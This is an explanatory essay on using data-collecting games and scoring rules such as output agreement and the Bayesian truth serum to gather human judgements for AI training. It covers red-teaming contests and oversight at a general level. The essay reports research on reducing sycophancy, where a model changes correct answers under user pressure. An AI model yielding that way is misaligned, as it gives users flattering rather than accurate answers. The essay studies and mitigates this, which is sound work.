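# Games and puzzles as a source of training data and oversight for AI

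## What data-collecting games are and what AI training needs from people

A game with a purpose is one whose ordinary play produces data or solutions that someone else needs, such as labels for pictures or the shapes of folded proteins. Players take part for entertainment, and the people who run the game keep the results. These games overlap with citizen science, research in which members of the public, usually unpaid, collect or analyse data. AI developers also need large amounts of human judgement, and games might supply some of it.

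Many of these games are modeled on the ESP Game, which went online in August 2003. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described it in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). At the time, computers could not tell what most pictures showed, search engines relied on nearby text, and paying people to describe every image on the web would have cost too much. The game paired two strangers who could not communicate and showed them the same picture. Each typed guesses at what the other was typing. Once both had typed the same word, they scored points and moved on, and a pair that matched on 15 pictures within two and a half minutes earned a large bonus. In one example, the first player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", the second types "handbag" and then "purse", and "purse" becomes a label for the picture. Players were not told to describe the picture, but it was the only thing they had in common,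 so typing a word about it was the easiest way to match.

A matched word then became a "taboo word", which later pairs could not use for that picture. This pushed them from general words such as "man" towards more specific ones and gave each picture several labels. When successive pairs passed on a picture, the server retired it. Von Ahn and Dabbish also planned for cheating, such as players agreeing in advance to type "a" every time. The server started games only at 30-second intervals, so that friends who logged in together would probably be paired with strangers, and it did not pair players with the same internet address. It could also replace a live partner with a recording of earlier play. The live version accepted a word after a single match. A stricter setting would have stored a word only after several pairs had agreed on it, a simple form of aggregation (combining many people's answers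 into one).

In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, and more than 80% of the players came back on another date. A pair produced 3.89 labels a minute, or about 117 per person per hour. To check the labels, von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people who had not played to describe 20 of the images in six words each. For every image, the three most common words were already among the game's labels. Another 15 people judged that about five of the first six labels would be useful for describing the image to someone who could not see it, and that almost none were irrelevant. These results are good, but the 20 images came from a pool that already had more than five labels each, which excluded pictures that pairs could rarely agree on. Google ran a licensed version from 2006 to 2011. Researchers later asked whether the scoring rewarded informative labels or just obvious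 ones.

### Three designs

The ESP Game was built from scratch around a task. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) lists several successors, including Google's Quick, Draw!, which collects freehand sketches, and HumanOrNot, which gathered conversations by having players guess whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Designing a new game lets the designer write the rules so that players must provide good data to win. But somebody has to invent a game worth playing, and machine-learning researchers often lack that skill.

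Gamification, a less ambitious approach, adds points, levels, rankings or stories to a task that is not itself a game. For example, the CommonsenseQA 2.0 project gave people scores and a sense of competition as they contributed to a set of questions about everyday knowledge. Such features can be added to almost any labelling job at modest cost, but they don't make the task itself more interesting.

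A research task can also be put inside an existing commercial game to reach that game's players. The shooter Borderlands 3, for example, contains a block puzzle built from data about the human gut. *Game-Based Discovery* (Phadke, Yadav and Ustymenko, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The puzzle is an optional side mission, which players enter with their existing character, and those who skip it produce no data. The game stores players' moves separately and sends them to a research organisation, and the studio can reward players with in-game currency or collectible items. The studio has to test the puzzle as thoroughly as the rest of the game, because a fault in it could crash the whole game. Researchers who want to change the task may have to wait for a game update, which a console maker may have to check first.

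Santy and colleagues knew of no data-collecting game in machine learning that had lasted. They contrast this with science projects that have kept their participants for years, such as Foldit, a protein-folding game, and Zooniverse, a platform where volunteers classify galaxies and many other things. Early enthusiasm like that for the ESP Game is therefore weak evidence that a game could supply an AI developer with data for long.

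### What alignment training takes from people

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but does not make it answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Alignment is the further work that makes a model more helpful and less harmful. People contribute by giving demonstrations, judging answers, attacking the system and overseeing it in use.

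A **demonstration** is a record of a person doing a task, from which a model can learn to do it. For a chatbot it is usually a request together with a good answer. Training a model to choose what the person chose in the same situation is called imitation learning. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that some organisations have people write these pairs from scratch, but most don't because it takes so much labour. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer who joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They invented questions that users might ask, wrote ideal answers, and then listed in detail what made each answer ideal, with one task taking hours.

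A player who supplied demonstrations would have to produce the finished work, such as an essay, a computer program or a series of moves. Some of this work has a ground truth, an independent standard for marking an answer right or wrong, such as whether a program runs or a puzzle is solved. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such standard, so, according to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write marking criteria.

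**Preference judgements.** Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing one. A person reads a request and two candidate replies and picks one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer by giving each output a score. Many of these datasets, Ziems and colleagues write, assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

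P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. The chance rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The formula gives each answer one score for everybody, so it treats disagreement between groups who want different things as random error.

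Here a player only has to click. But most pairs have no ground truth, because the developer is trying to learn the person's own preference. The exception is a pair in which one answer contains a clear factual error. For other pairs, the developer can check whether people agree with one another or whether someone gives the same verdict twice, but neither check shows that the verdict is a good one.

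**Red-teaming** is the deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave so that its faults can be found and fixed. Paid workers do much of it, and Ziems and colleagues warn that related safety work often involves long exposure to disturbing material. Red-teaming resembles a game because it has an opponent and a way to win. A player would have to submit a successful attack, including both the messages sent and the system's reply. Marking is simple when the organiser defines the fault in advance, such as revealing a secret password, because the password either appears in the reply or does not. When the goal is a "harmful" reply, people have to judge whether the reply is harmful, and they disagree.

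**Oversight.** People also have to check what an AI system does once it is in use, and be able to correct it. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that these conversations can include sensitive personal information. A company could hardly give that material to anonymous players. With safer material, players would have to judge the system's work and, ideally, point to the mistake. An organiser can plant known errors and count how many a player finds. But there is usually no answer key in real use, and players who do well on planted errors may still miss unexpected ones.

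### Why the value of human data is now in question

Developers have found substitutes for much of this human input. Stanford's Alpaca model learned to follow instructions from examples that another language model had written. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges its own answers against written principles and rewrites them. In a related method, a model replaces the person who picks the better answer. Ziems and colleagues object that such methods shift decisions from many contributors to the few people who write the principles and prompts. Their objection is a reason to want a broad range of human views, but a game's organisers would still have to show that adding human judgements produces a better model.

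Some of the data that developers buy as human may come from a machine. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. Among online research participants, AI use appears to vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected it in under 10% of survey responses on Prolific, a marketplace for paid research participants, and in over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found ChatGPT's help in only 1% of Prolific submissions, with no increase over more than three years. Neither study covered AI companies' contractors, so how much alignment data is affected remains unknown, but the findings are evidence against any blanket claim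 that paid workers now leave their tasks to AI.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, many of whom feared that crowd workers' use of language models would make answers more uniform and lose the variety in human views. Human judgement can drift towards a model's even when people do the work themselves. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and pulled their labels towards the model's. When the researchers then evaluated a model against the assisted labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

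The remedy Santy and colleagues propose is intrinsic motivation, which is wanting to do something for its own sake. They argue that people do not look for shortcuts in a hobby they enjoy, whereas relying heavily on pay can weaken intrinsic motivation, an effect called crowding out. They see games as the most promising way to get structured data from willing participants. They base their argument on psychology and past projects, and do not compare players' data with paid workers' data on the same task.

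### Three tests and the evidence for them

A game meant to supply alignment data has to motivate people to come, make an effort and return. The ESP Game did this well for its first four months.

A data-collecting game also has to attract suitable people. Players choose whether to take part, and the resulting skew is called self-selection. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations and ratings for training chatbots, drew more than 13,000 contributors. Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of its annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. Such a skew hardly matters for labelling a picture of a dog, but it matters a great deal if the ratings are meant to represent what people in general want from an AI system. For red-teaming, an organiser may welcome a crowd made up mostly of skilled attackers.

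Finally, the data have to be valid for their use. Players try to score, and the score may reward something a little different from what the developer needs. An ESP label is a guess at the word a stranger will type next. Such labels work well for image search, but von Ahn and Dabbish acknowledged that explanatory sentences, which their game did not produce, would help blind users more.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these tests. Mathematical analysis of a scoring rule can show what a player who cared only about points would do, though real players may care about other things. Controlled experiments can show that a game caused a difference by randomly assigning people to the game or to a plain version of the task, but they are often short and often use paid participants. Records of working games and contests cover real players and results, sometimes over many years, but usually lack a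 comparison group. Mass online surveys can gather millions of judgements and reveal patterns among the people who answered, but they don't show what everyone else thinks. Participation logs record who took part and how unevenly they shared the work, but don't cover people who never took part.

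## Theory of scoring and honest play

A game has to award points soon after a player answers, but the people running it usually don't know the right answer, which is why they need players. Von Ahn and Dabbish sorted games like their own into three templates. In each template, players earn points for a result that the game's server can check and that is more likely when their answers are true.

### Three templates

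**Output agreement** applies the ESP Game's rule to any kind of input. Partners who cannot communicate score when their outputs match, and a true description is the most likely match. The rule can also collect preferences. *Input-Agreement* (Law and von Ahn, 2009) describes Matchin, a game in which two players see a pair of images and each votes for the image they think their partner will prefer. They score if their votes match, and the combined votes produce a ranking of the images.

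In an **inversion problem**, one player, the describer, receives an input, such as the word "milk", and sends clues about it, such as "it is white". The other player, the guesser, has to guess the input, and both succeed only if the guess is right. False clues would mislead the guesser, so the describer does best by sending true and informative ones. The organisers keep the clues as data.

With **input agreement**, two players each receive an item and type descriptions that both can see. They then decide whether they have the same item, and they score only if both are correct. Law and von Ahn devised this rule for TagATune, a game for labelling sound and music, after output agreement had worked badly in an early version. One player might type "cars on a street" and the other "traffic", and neither would score. Players passed on 36% of clips in the early version and 0.5% of rounds under the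 new rule, although the new version also included music, which may be easier to describe than other sounds. The game has to be cooperative, because players competing against their partners would gain by misleading them.

In an inversion or input-agreement game, the server holds the correct answer for each round, which is either the secret word or whether the two clips are the same, so players don't have to guess what most people would say. But they can score by passing information that is useless as data. TagATune's players typed "same" 12,610 times and "diff" 11,046 times to tell their partners how they were voting, which put both words among the 15 most common labels. These were easy to filter out, but a false moral view would be much harder to detect. A describer could give clues to an invented opinion as easily as to a sincere one, and the guesser would still guess it.

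### What agreement rewards

Game theorists have worked out what a player who cares only about points would do under output agreement. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, assumed that every picture has a list of relevant words, ranked by how common they are in English. Each player chooses how much effort to make, then the order in which to type the words that come to mind. Low effort brings only the most common words to mind, while high effort draws on the whole list. The ESP Game gave the same points for any match, so the model assumes that players want to match as early as possible. Jain and Parkes proved that making little effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium unless all words are equally common. A common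 word is more likely to be on the partner's list too, and typing it first brings the match sooner. Low effort is the best choice even if the partner makes a high effort, as long as the partner also starts with common words.

Records of real play fit this result. Jain and Parkes cite a study of Google's version of the game in which researchers built a bot that guessed the next label without access to the picture. It used only the taboo words, which are the labels that earlier pairs had used. On pictures with at least one taboo word, the bot agreed with a human player 81% of the time.

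A different scoring rule can change this. If players prefer to match on rare words and don't care about speed, typing the most common words first is always worse than some other order, and typing the rarest first is an equilibrium. High effort can also be part of an equilibrium, for example, when word frequencies follow Zipf's law and each step towards rarer words adds a fixed number of points. Under Zipf's law, which English roughly follows, the second most common word is about half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Because organisers don't know the full list of words in advance, Jain and Parkes suggest adjusting the points as more people play. Their model assumes that every word on the list fits the picture, so it covers how informative an answer is but not whether the player believes it.

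Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, analysed output agreement for any kind of question and proved that it has an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that their common knowledge supports. Common knowledge here means what both players know, what both know that both know, and so on without end. In that equilibrium, the players' answers leave out what only one of them knows. For example, a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the partner may not know the species.

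Waggoner and Chen also proved that if nobody checks the answers, no scoring rule can guarantee anything more specific than common knowledge unless its designer assumes something about what the players know. Almost every such rule has equilibria in which players ignore the question, for example by all typing the letter "a". Pairing strangers at random makes such a plan harder to arrange but does not remove the incentive.

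Two players can even both know the right answer and both report a wrong one. One of Waggoner and Chen's examples has three possible situations. The right answer is A in situation X (40% probability) and B in situations Y (35%) and Z (25%). Amanda can recognise X but cannot tell Y from Z. Ben can recognise Z but cannot tell X from Y. If Ben is honest, he says A whenever he is unsure, because X is more likely than Y. When Amanda sees that the situation is not X, she knows the answer is B. But Y is more likely than Z, and Ben says A in Y, so she says A to match him. Amanda now says A in every situation, so Ben does best to do the same, even in Z, where both players know the answer is B.

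The same reasoning applies to moral and political questions. Suppose players in a game judge whether some act is wrong, 70% think it is, and each player earns a point for matching a random partner. If the others answer honestly, a player in the minority expects 0.3 points for an honest answer and 0.7 for giving the majority's answer. If everyone in the minority works this out, the recorded vote is unanimous. Any remaining dissent comes from people who wrongly believe that most others agree with them. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, make the same criticism of any survey that rewards the most popular answer.

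In Matchin, players guess which image their partner prefers. This is harmless when the aim is to find images that many people like, but a reward model trained on moral judgements collected this way would predict what people think most people believe. The Bradley–Terry formula already treats disagreement between groups as random error, and with this method much of that disagreement would never reach the training data.

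### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a rule in 2004 that does not favour the majority. Under his Bayesian truth serum, each player answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The answer then earns an information score:

information score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, computed from the average of the predictions' logarithms. An answer scores well if it is more common than players predicted, even if few people gave it.

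Suppose 30% of players answer yes, and the average predictions were 20% for yes and 80% for no. With natural logarithms, each yes earns log(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, and each no earns log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The minority answer scores higher here, but it would have scored lower under output agreement, where a yes has a 30% chance of a match and a no has a 70% chance.

The full rule adds a score for the prediction, which gives players a reason to predict carefully. For each possible answer, the organiser multiplies the actual share by log(predicted share / actual share), and then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less. If the actual shares were 30% yes and 70% no, a player who predicted 20% yes and 80% no would get 0.30 × log(0.20/0.30) + 0.70 × log(0.80/0.70), or about −0.03.

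Players don't know the actual shares when they answer, so the case for honesty depends on what each player expects. Weaver and Prelec use the question "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your income tax return?" People who have done it tend to think it more common than other people do. If someone who has exaggerated estimates that 60% of people have, and expects those who haven't to estimate 40%, they should expect the average prediction to fall between 40% and 60%, below their own estimate of the true share. To them, "yes" therefore looks likely to be surprisingly common. Someone who has never exaggerated can reason in the same way about "no". Each person expects to score best by telling the truth, even if they know they are in a minority.

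The proof requires strong assumptions. Players must start with the same beliefs about the population (a common prior) and use Bayes' rule to treat their own answer as evidence about other people. The group must be large enough that one answer hardly changes the share of people giving each answer. Each player must also expect the others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, since people who give the same answer often make very different predictions.

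Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 scoring rules of this general kind and describes versions that work with two or three people, though these are usually more complex. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies a related method to language models, calls the common prior the biggest barrier to practical use and gives a proof that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace it.

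Collusion is a harder problem. If everyone agrees to answer yes and to predict 100% yes, the information score is log(1/1), which is zero, and the organiser learns nothing. In the standard version of the serum, which gives the two scores equal weight, the players' totals add up to zero whatever they report, so the group earns no more by being honest than by colluding.

Leaderboards and prizes can also weaken the incentive to be honest, because a player just below the cut-off for a prize may prefer a risky answer to an honest one. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual proofs that honesty is the best strategy concern a player's average score and assume that every extra point is worth the same. For questions in which each player's private information takes one of two values, they designed a rule under which honesty is at least as likely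 as any other strategy to reach any given score.

Players also have to understand the scoring rule or trust the person who describes it. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 133 people saw 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and said which they recognised. The researchers told one group that the scoring method rewarded honesty, and paid $25 to those who scored in its top third. This group claimed to recognise fewer invented items than a control group did, and about as many real ones, even when the researchers offered 10 cents for every item recognised. But the improvement may have come from the announcement rather than the scoring formula. Lehmann calls such announcements "the intimidation method" and finds that they reliably make answers more accurate, whatever the formula. He also warns that they can be untrue, since honesty is the best strategy only if the formula's assumptions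 hold, and that respondents may stop believing them. People who play a game for months have plenty of time to discover that such an announcement is untrue.

Some evidence supports the formula itself. When Weaver and Prelec paid people by their scores without explaining the rule, claims to recognise invented items fell as the survey went on. But Lehmann describes an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with peer prediction, a close relative of the serum. Players could see what each combination of reports would pay, and they soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. People on a fixed wage were more honest. The experiment favoured the fixed wage, because cheating was unusually easy and honesty took no effort. Still, for a question about values that a player can answer without research, giving every answer the same points may well be safer than using a scoring formula.

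The serum has worked well on a language model. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) sampled a group of answers to each question from one model, paired each answer with a prediction of the others, and trained the model with the serum's score as the reward. The training didn't use an answer key. On true/false questions, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Samples from one model share the same weights and prompt, so Mytsyk and colleagues could argue that they also share a prior. Human strangers don't, so this result is weak evidence of how the serum would work in a public game.

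Even a truth serum that worked perfectly would only make people report what they believe. In the example above, "yes" scored higher than "no" because players had underestimated its support. That is not evidence that "yes" is the better moral view. A developer could use the score to encourage honesty, but should not use it to decide whose values count for more.

### Scoring against a target

Lehmann recommends scoring answers against the truth where someone can check it. Honesty is then the best strategy whatever other players do, at least for players who want the highest average score. This still holds if there is only a fixed chance that someone will check any given answer, so a game can mix questions with known answers among the rest, as long as players cannot tell which is which.

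Many games have too few known answers to score players against, so they use a stand-in that a computer can calculate. Foldit scores a protein's shape with an energy function, a formula that estimates how stable the shape would be. Some red-teaming contests use an automatic judge, and a labelling game can use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. These stand-ins give instant feedback automatically, without requiring players to agree with one another. But players search for whatever scores highest, so if the stand-in has faults, some of the highest scores will come from those faults.

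An imperfect judge causes more trouble when players search harder. If players send 1,000 attacks against a chatbot, only one works, and the automatic judge wrongly passes 1% of the failures, about 10 failed attacks will count as wins alongside the real one. Most of the winning entries are then false, even though the judge is right 99% of the time. Players who notice what fooled the judge can also repeat the trick. This is useful if the organiser wants to find faults in the judge, and some Foldit players have exposed weaknesses in the game's scoring this way. But it does harm if the winning entries go straight into training.

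Using a classifier to check human labels creates a further problem, because the labels are supposed to teach a classifier something new. *Train the Spire* (Nanninga, Selim and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-player card game in which each card shows an image from an eye-tracking recording. The player drags a label onto the card, which gains experience and eventually becomes stronger if the classifier accepts the label, and loses experience if it doesn't. The researchers trained the classifier on only 66 images, six for each of 11 categories, and the game has 11,989 others for players to label. No second player or expert checks the labels during play.

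Players lose experience when they correct the classifier's mistakes, so the game discourages the labels that would improve the model. Honest players do gain when the classifier is right, but their labels only repeat what it could already produce. Suppose the classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 images. A player who labels every image correctly is penalised 200 times, while one who learns to imitate the classifier is never penalised and submits 200 wrong labels. The penalties also help players learn what the classifier will accept.

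Nanninga and colleagues recognise that players may imitate the model. They propose retraining it repeatedly on players' labels and checking each new version against a separate set of 66 images before using it. But if players have copied the classifier's mistakes, retraining will reinforce those mistakes. The check would catch a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline, because with 66 images and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is about five percentage points. In their planned study, they would retrain the classifier only after play had ended, so the remedy remains untested. Scoring players only on hidden images that experts had already labelled would remove the reward for copying the classifier's mistakes, but it would need more of the expert work that the game was meant to save.

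The same problem would arise in a game where people look for an AI system's mistakes and a similar system marks their answers. If both systems make the same mistake, a player who spots it loses points. The table shows which scoring methods suit each of the four kinds of alignment data.

| Kind of data | Known answer or automatic test | Agreement with other players | Bayesian truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
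| Demonstration | Works if a test exists, such as whether a program runs or a puzzle is solved. An essay has no such test. | Works badly, because two good essays rarely match. | Does not apply directly, because the serum needs a fixed list of answers. |
| Preference judgement | Works only for pairs in which one answer contains a clear error. | Possible, but players gain by guessing the majority's choice. | Possible in a large group. It encourages honest choices if its assumptions hold. |
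| Red-teaming | Works if the organiser defines the fault exactly, such as revealing a password. Players can fool an automatic judge of "harmful" replies. | Players can vote on whether a reply is harmful, but gain by following the usual standard. | Possible for the same vote, but not for the attack itself. |
| Oversight | Works for planted errors, but gives no credit for finding unknown ones. | Possible, but a player who alone spots a subtle error loses points. | Possible for yes-or-no verdicts. It encourages honesty but cannot confirm that a verdict is correct. |

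## Experiments on points, prizes and motivation

Players want to enjoy themselves as well as score points, but formal models of scoring assume that they care only about points. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested whether rewards can spoil an activity that people already like. Almost every data-collecting game awards points and some pay money, so their designers need to know when rewards help and when they do harm.

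### Rewards that backfire

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, studied preschool children who already liked drawing. They promised one group a certificate for drawing and gave it to them afterward, gave a second group the certificate as a surprise, and gave a third group nothing. A week or two later, the researchers put the drawing materials back in the classroom without offering a reward. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17–18% in the other two groups. Judges also gave slightly lower ratings to the pictures these children had drawn for the certificate. The surprise certificate did not reduce later drawing, so the drop seems to come from expecting a reward.

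Edward Deci had found much the same in 1971 with college students and a puzzle called Soma. Everyone played freely in the first session. In the second, Deci paid one group for solving the puzzle, and in the third he paid nobody. The students he had paid then spent less time on the puzzle than the others.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why rewards can reduce motivation. One is that people work out their own motives by watching what they do, so a child who draws for a certificate concludes that the certificate was the reason. The other is that people need to feel in control of their actions, and a reward makes an activity they chose feel like an obligation.

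Both experiments measured what people did after the reward had stopped. Games normally award points for as long as they run, so these results apply most directly to contests that have ended, or to players who have already won every badge.

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, tested how well people perform while the reward is still on offer. At the University of Haifa, 160 students had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions of the kind used in university entrance tests. All were paid 60 shekels for turning up. The researchers offered four groups of 40 students different amounts for each correct answer. Students offered nothing extra averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those offered a tenth of a shekel averaged 23.1, those offered one shekel averaged 34.7, and those offered three averaged 34.1.

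The drop with tiny payments is less certain than its fame suggests. If the payment made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. Much of the gap also came from people who hardly tried. Eleven students in the tiny-payment group got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six in the group offered nothing. Without these students, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a real game, people who stopped trying would probably leave.

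A second experiment gave a similar result outside the laboratory. Pairs of Israeli teenagers collected for charity door to door, in three groups of 30 pairs. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs promised 1% of their takings collected 154, and pairs promised 10% collected 219. Nine of the pairs promised 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. Here the small payment seems to have affected keen collectors too, because the ten best unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels and the ten best pairs promised 1% averaged 316.

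Gneezy and Rustichini think that any offer of money makes people treat a task as paid work and judge whether the pay is worth the effort. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) consider another explanation, that people may infer from the offer that the task is hard or boring. Either way, a game that offers a few cents for each label could do worse than one that offers nothing. Designers may not expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini let 53 other students earn a shekel for each of a test-taker's correct answers and offer the test-taker a tenth of it as an incentive. Forty-six chose to offer the incentive, although, on the figures above, it made the test-taker do worse.

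Differences between people were also large. Decision Science News notes that the biggest gap between the medians of two pay groups was 13 correct answers, the same as the gap between the first and third quartiles within the one-shekel group. Attracting the right players may therefore help an organiser as much as choosing the right reward.

### The dispute over when rewards do harm

By the mid-1990s, about 100 experiments had tested how rewards affect intrinsic motivation, and researchers who pooled them disagreed about the result. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended their finding that rewards do harm only in a narrow set of conditions that teachers and employers can easily avoid. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found harm in many more conditions. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects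 of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, then argued that Cameron's group had repeated the same kinds of error across its meta-analyses.

Both sides find that tangible rewards, such as money, can do harm when people expect them and the task is interesting, and that praise tends to increase interest. They differ mainly over rewards for doing well. Deci's side finds that these also reduce interest, while Cameron's finds that they usually leave it unchanged or raise it.

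A cash prize for the best player is a tangible reward for doing well, so its effect on motivation is disputed. Points are harder to classify, because a score that shows players they are improving is close to praise, but points they can exchange for something valuable are closer to pay. The task also matters, because rewards can crowd out enjoyment only if people enjoy the task to begin with, and much data labelling is so dull that they have little enjoyment to lose.

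### Pay, meaning and points in data tasks

Experiments on data work have mostly found that incentives increase the amount of work people do much more than its accuracy. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to put shuffled traffic images into the order in which a camera had taken them. Workers on higher pay sorted more sets, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than workers on lower pay. The payment method did affect quality in a second experiment, with word puzzles, where paying for each completed puzzle produced better work at lower cost than paying for each word.

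Telling workers what a task is for can also increase their output. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images. They told one group that the labels marked tumour cells and would help medical researchers, gave a second group no explanation, and told a third that the labels would be thrown away. Workers who knew the medical purpose were more likely to take the job and labelled more images than the group given no explanation, but their accuracy was about the same. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away labelled as many images as the group given no explanation, but less accurately. An explanation can be a single sentence, so game designers should at least tell players what their answers are for, provided the explanation is true.

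Elisa Mekler and colleagues tested points, levels and leaderboards separately on people annotating images. *JunkCorp*, by Nielsen, Hyttel and Sørensen, reports that the people with these features annotated more images than a control group, but that their intrinsic motivation was no different. In another experiment, Mekler's team combined points with an explanation of the task's scientific value, and this combination did best on the number of annotations, their quality and intrinsic motivation. Neither experiment followed people over time.

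A story may hold players' interest better than points. Prestopnik and Tang compared two citizen science games with the same kind of classification task. Happy Match presents the task openly as science and awards points, while Forgotten Island makes it part of an adventure and rewards players with more of the story. Prestopnik and Tang hoped that immersion would keep people who usually contribute a little and then leave. But players spent only about an hour with Forgotten Island, too little to finish the story, so the test could not show whether they would have stayed. The games also differ in much more than the story, so it is hard to say what caused any difference in results.

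Nielsen and colleagues, three students at Aalborg University, made a cleaner comparison with two versions of an app for marking litter in photographs. Both had leaderboards, progress bars and group tasks, but only one had a story. Players of the story version reported somewhat higher intrinsic motivation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was small and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

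Some game features fail even in the first session. *A User-Centered Approach to Gamify the Manual Creation of Training Data* (Alaghbari, Mitschick and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which 20 people drew boxes around objects in videos. The game had levels, a progress bar and an optional leaderboard. The players liked it but found it increasingly repetitive, drew inaccurate boxes and did not want to spend more time on it. The study had no plain version for comparison, so we can't tell whether the game made the boxes worse. The designer reported that it was difficult to make levels harder while keeping the labels accurate, a problem that commercial games don't have.

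### What the pooled results add

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) also found a division between quantity and quality, in a much larger collection of studies. It pooled 183 samples from school, work and physical activity, with 212,468 people in all. Intrinsic motivation correlated at 0.35 with the quality of performance and at 0.26 with its quantity. When motivation and incentives were considered together, intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of quality and incentives were the better predictor of quantity. Intrinsic motivation also predicted performance less well when the incentive depended directly on performance, as crowding-out theory would suggest.

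These correlations are moderate, and they don't prove that enjoyment causes good work, since people often enjoy what they are already good at. Still, the correlations give developers more reason to care about enjoyment when they need careful judgements than when they need a million simple labels.

Money may have less effect on performance than economists usually assume. In a meta-analysis of economics experiments, Irsova corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results more often than null ones. After this correction, financial incentives improved performance only weakly in laboratory experiments.

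Sailer and Homner (2020) pooled experiments on gamification in education in *The Gamification of Learning*. Compared with ordinary teaching, game features improved knowledge by 0.49 standard deviations, motivation by 0.36 and behaviour, such as practical skills, by 0.25. Only the effect on knowledge held up when they restricted the analysis to the more rigorous studies. Even that effect may not carry over to data collection, because students benefit from what they learn, while good image labelling mostly benefits people other than the labeller.

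### The case for relying on enjoyment

Santy and colleagues draw on the psychology of rewards to argue that AI developers should redesign how they collect human data. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers need human data that is both good and plentiful. Good data is "natural", meaning that it records how people behave when instructions and rewards are not distorting what they do.
2. Paid platforms rely on outside rewards, which gradually crowd out workers' interest. The platforms respond with more pay and tighter control, and workers respond with shortcuts, such as giving the task to a language model.
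3. Paid platforms also cut work into tasks that take seconds. This increases output, but workers lose sight of its purpose and become careless.
4. Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source software projects attract large numbers of good contributions with little or no pay, because contributors find the activity worthwhile.
5. Games have rules that give the resulting data a structure, and people play them by choice. A well-designed game could therefore improve both the quality and the quantity of data.

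The claim about pay has the weakest support. Lepper and Deci studied activities that people already enjoyed, whereas many workers on Mechanical Turk came for the money. Santy and colleagues describe a decline in workers' interest but do not measure it. They also cite Mason and Watts as evidence that higher pay brings greater effort and better work, but in that experiment higher pay led people to do more work and did not change their accuracy. This is evidence against raising pay to improve accuracy, but it does not show that pay makes data worse.

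Chandler and Kapelner's experiment gives some support to the claim about purpose, because workers were less accurate when they knew their work was useless. But all the workers did the same repetitive task, so a developer might be able to restore a sense of purpose by explaining the project, without building a game.

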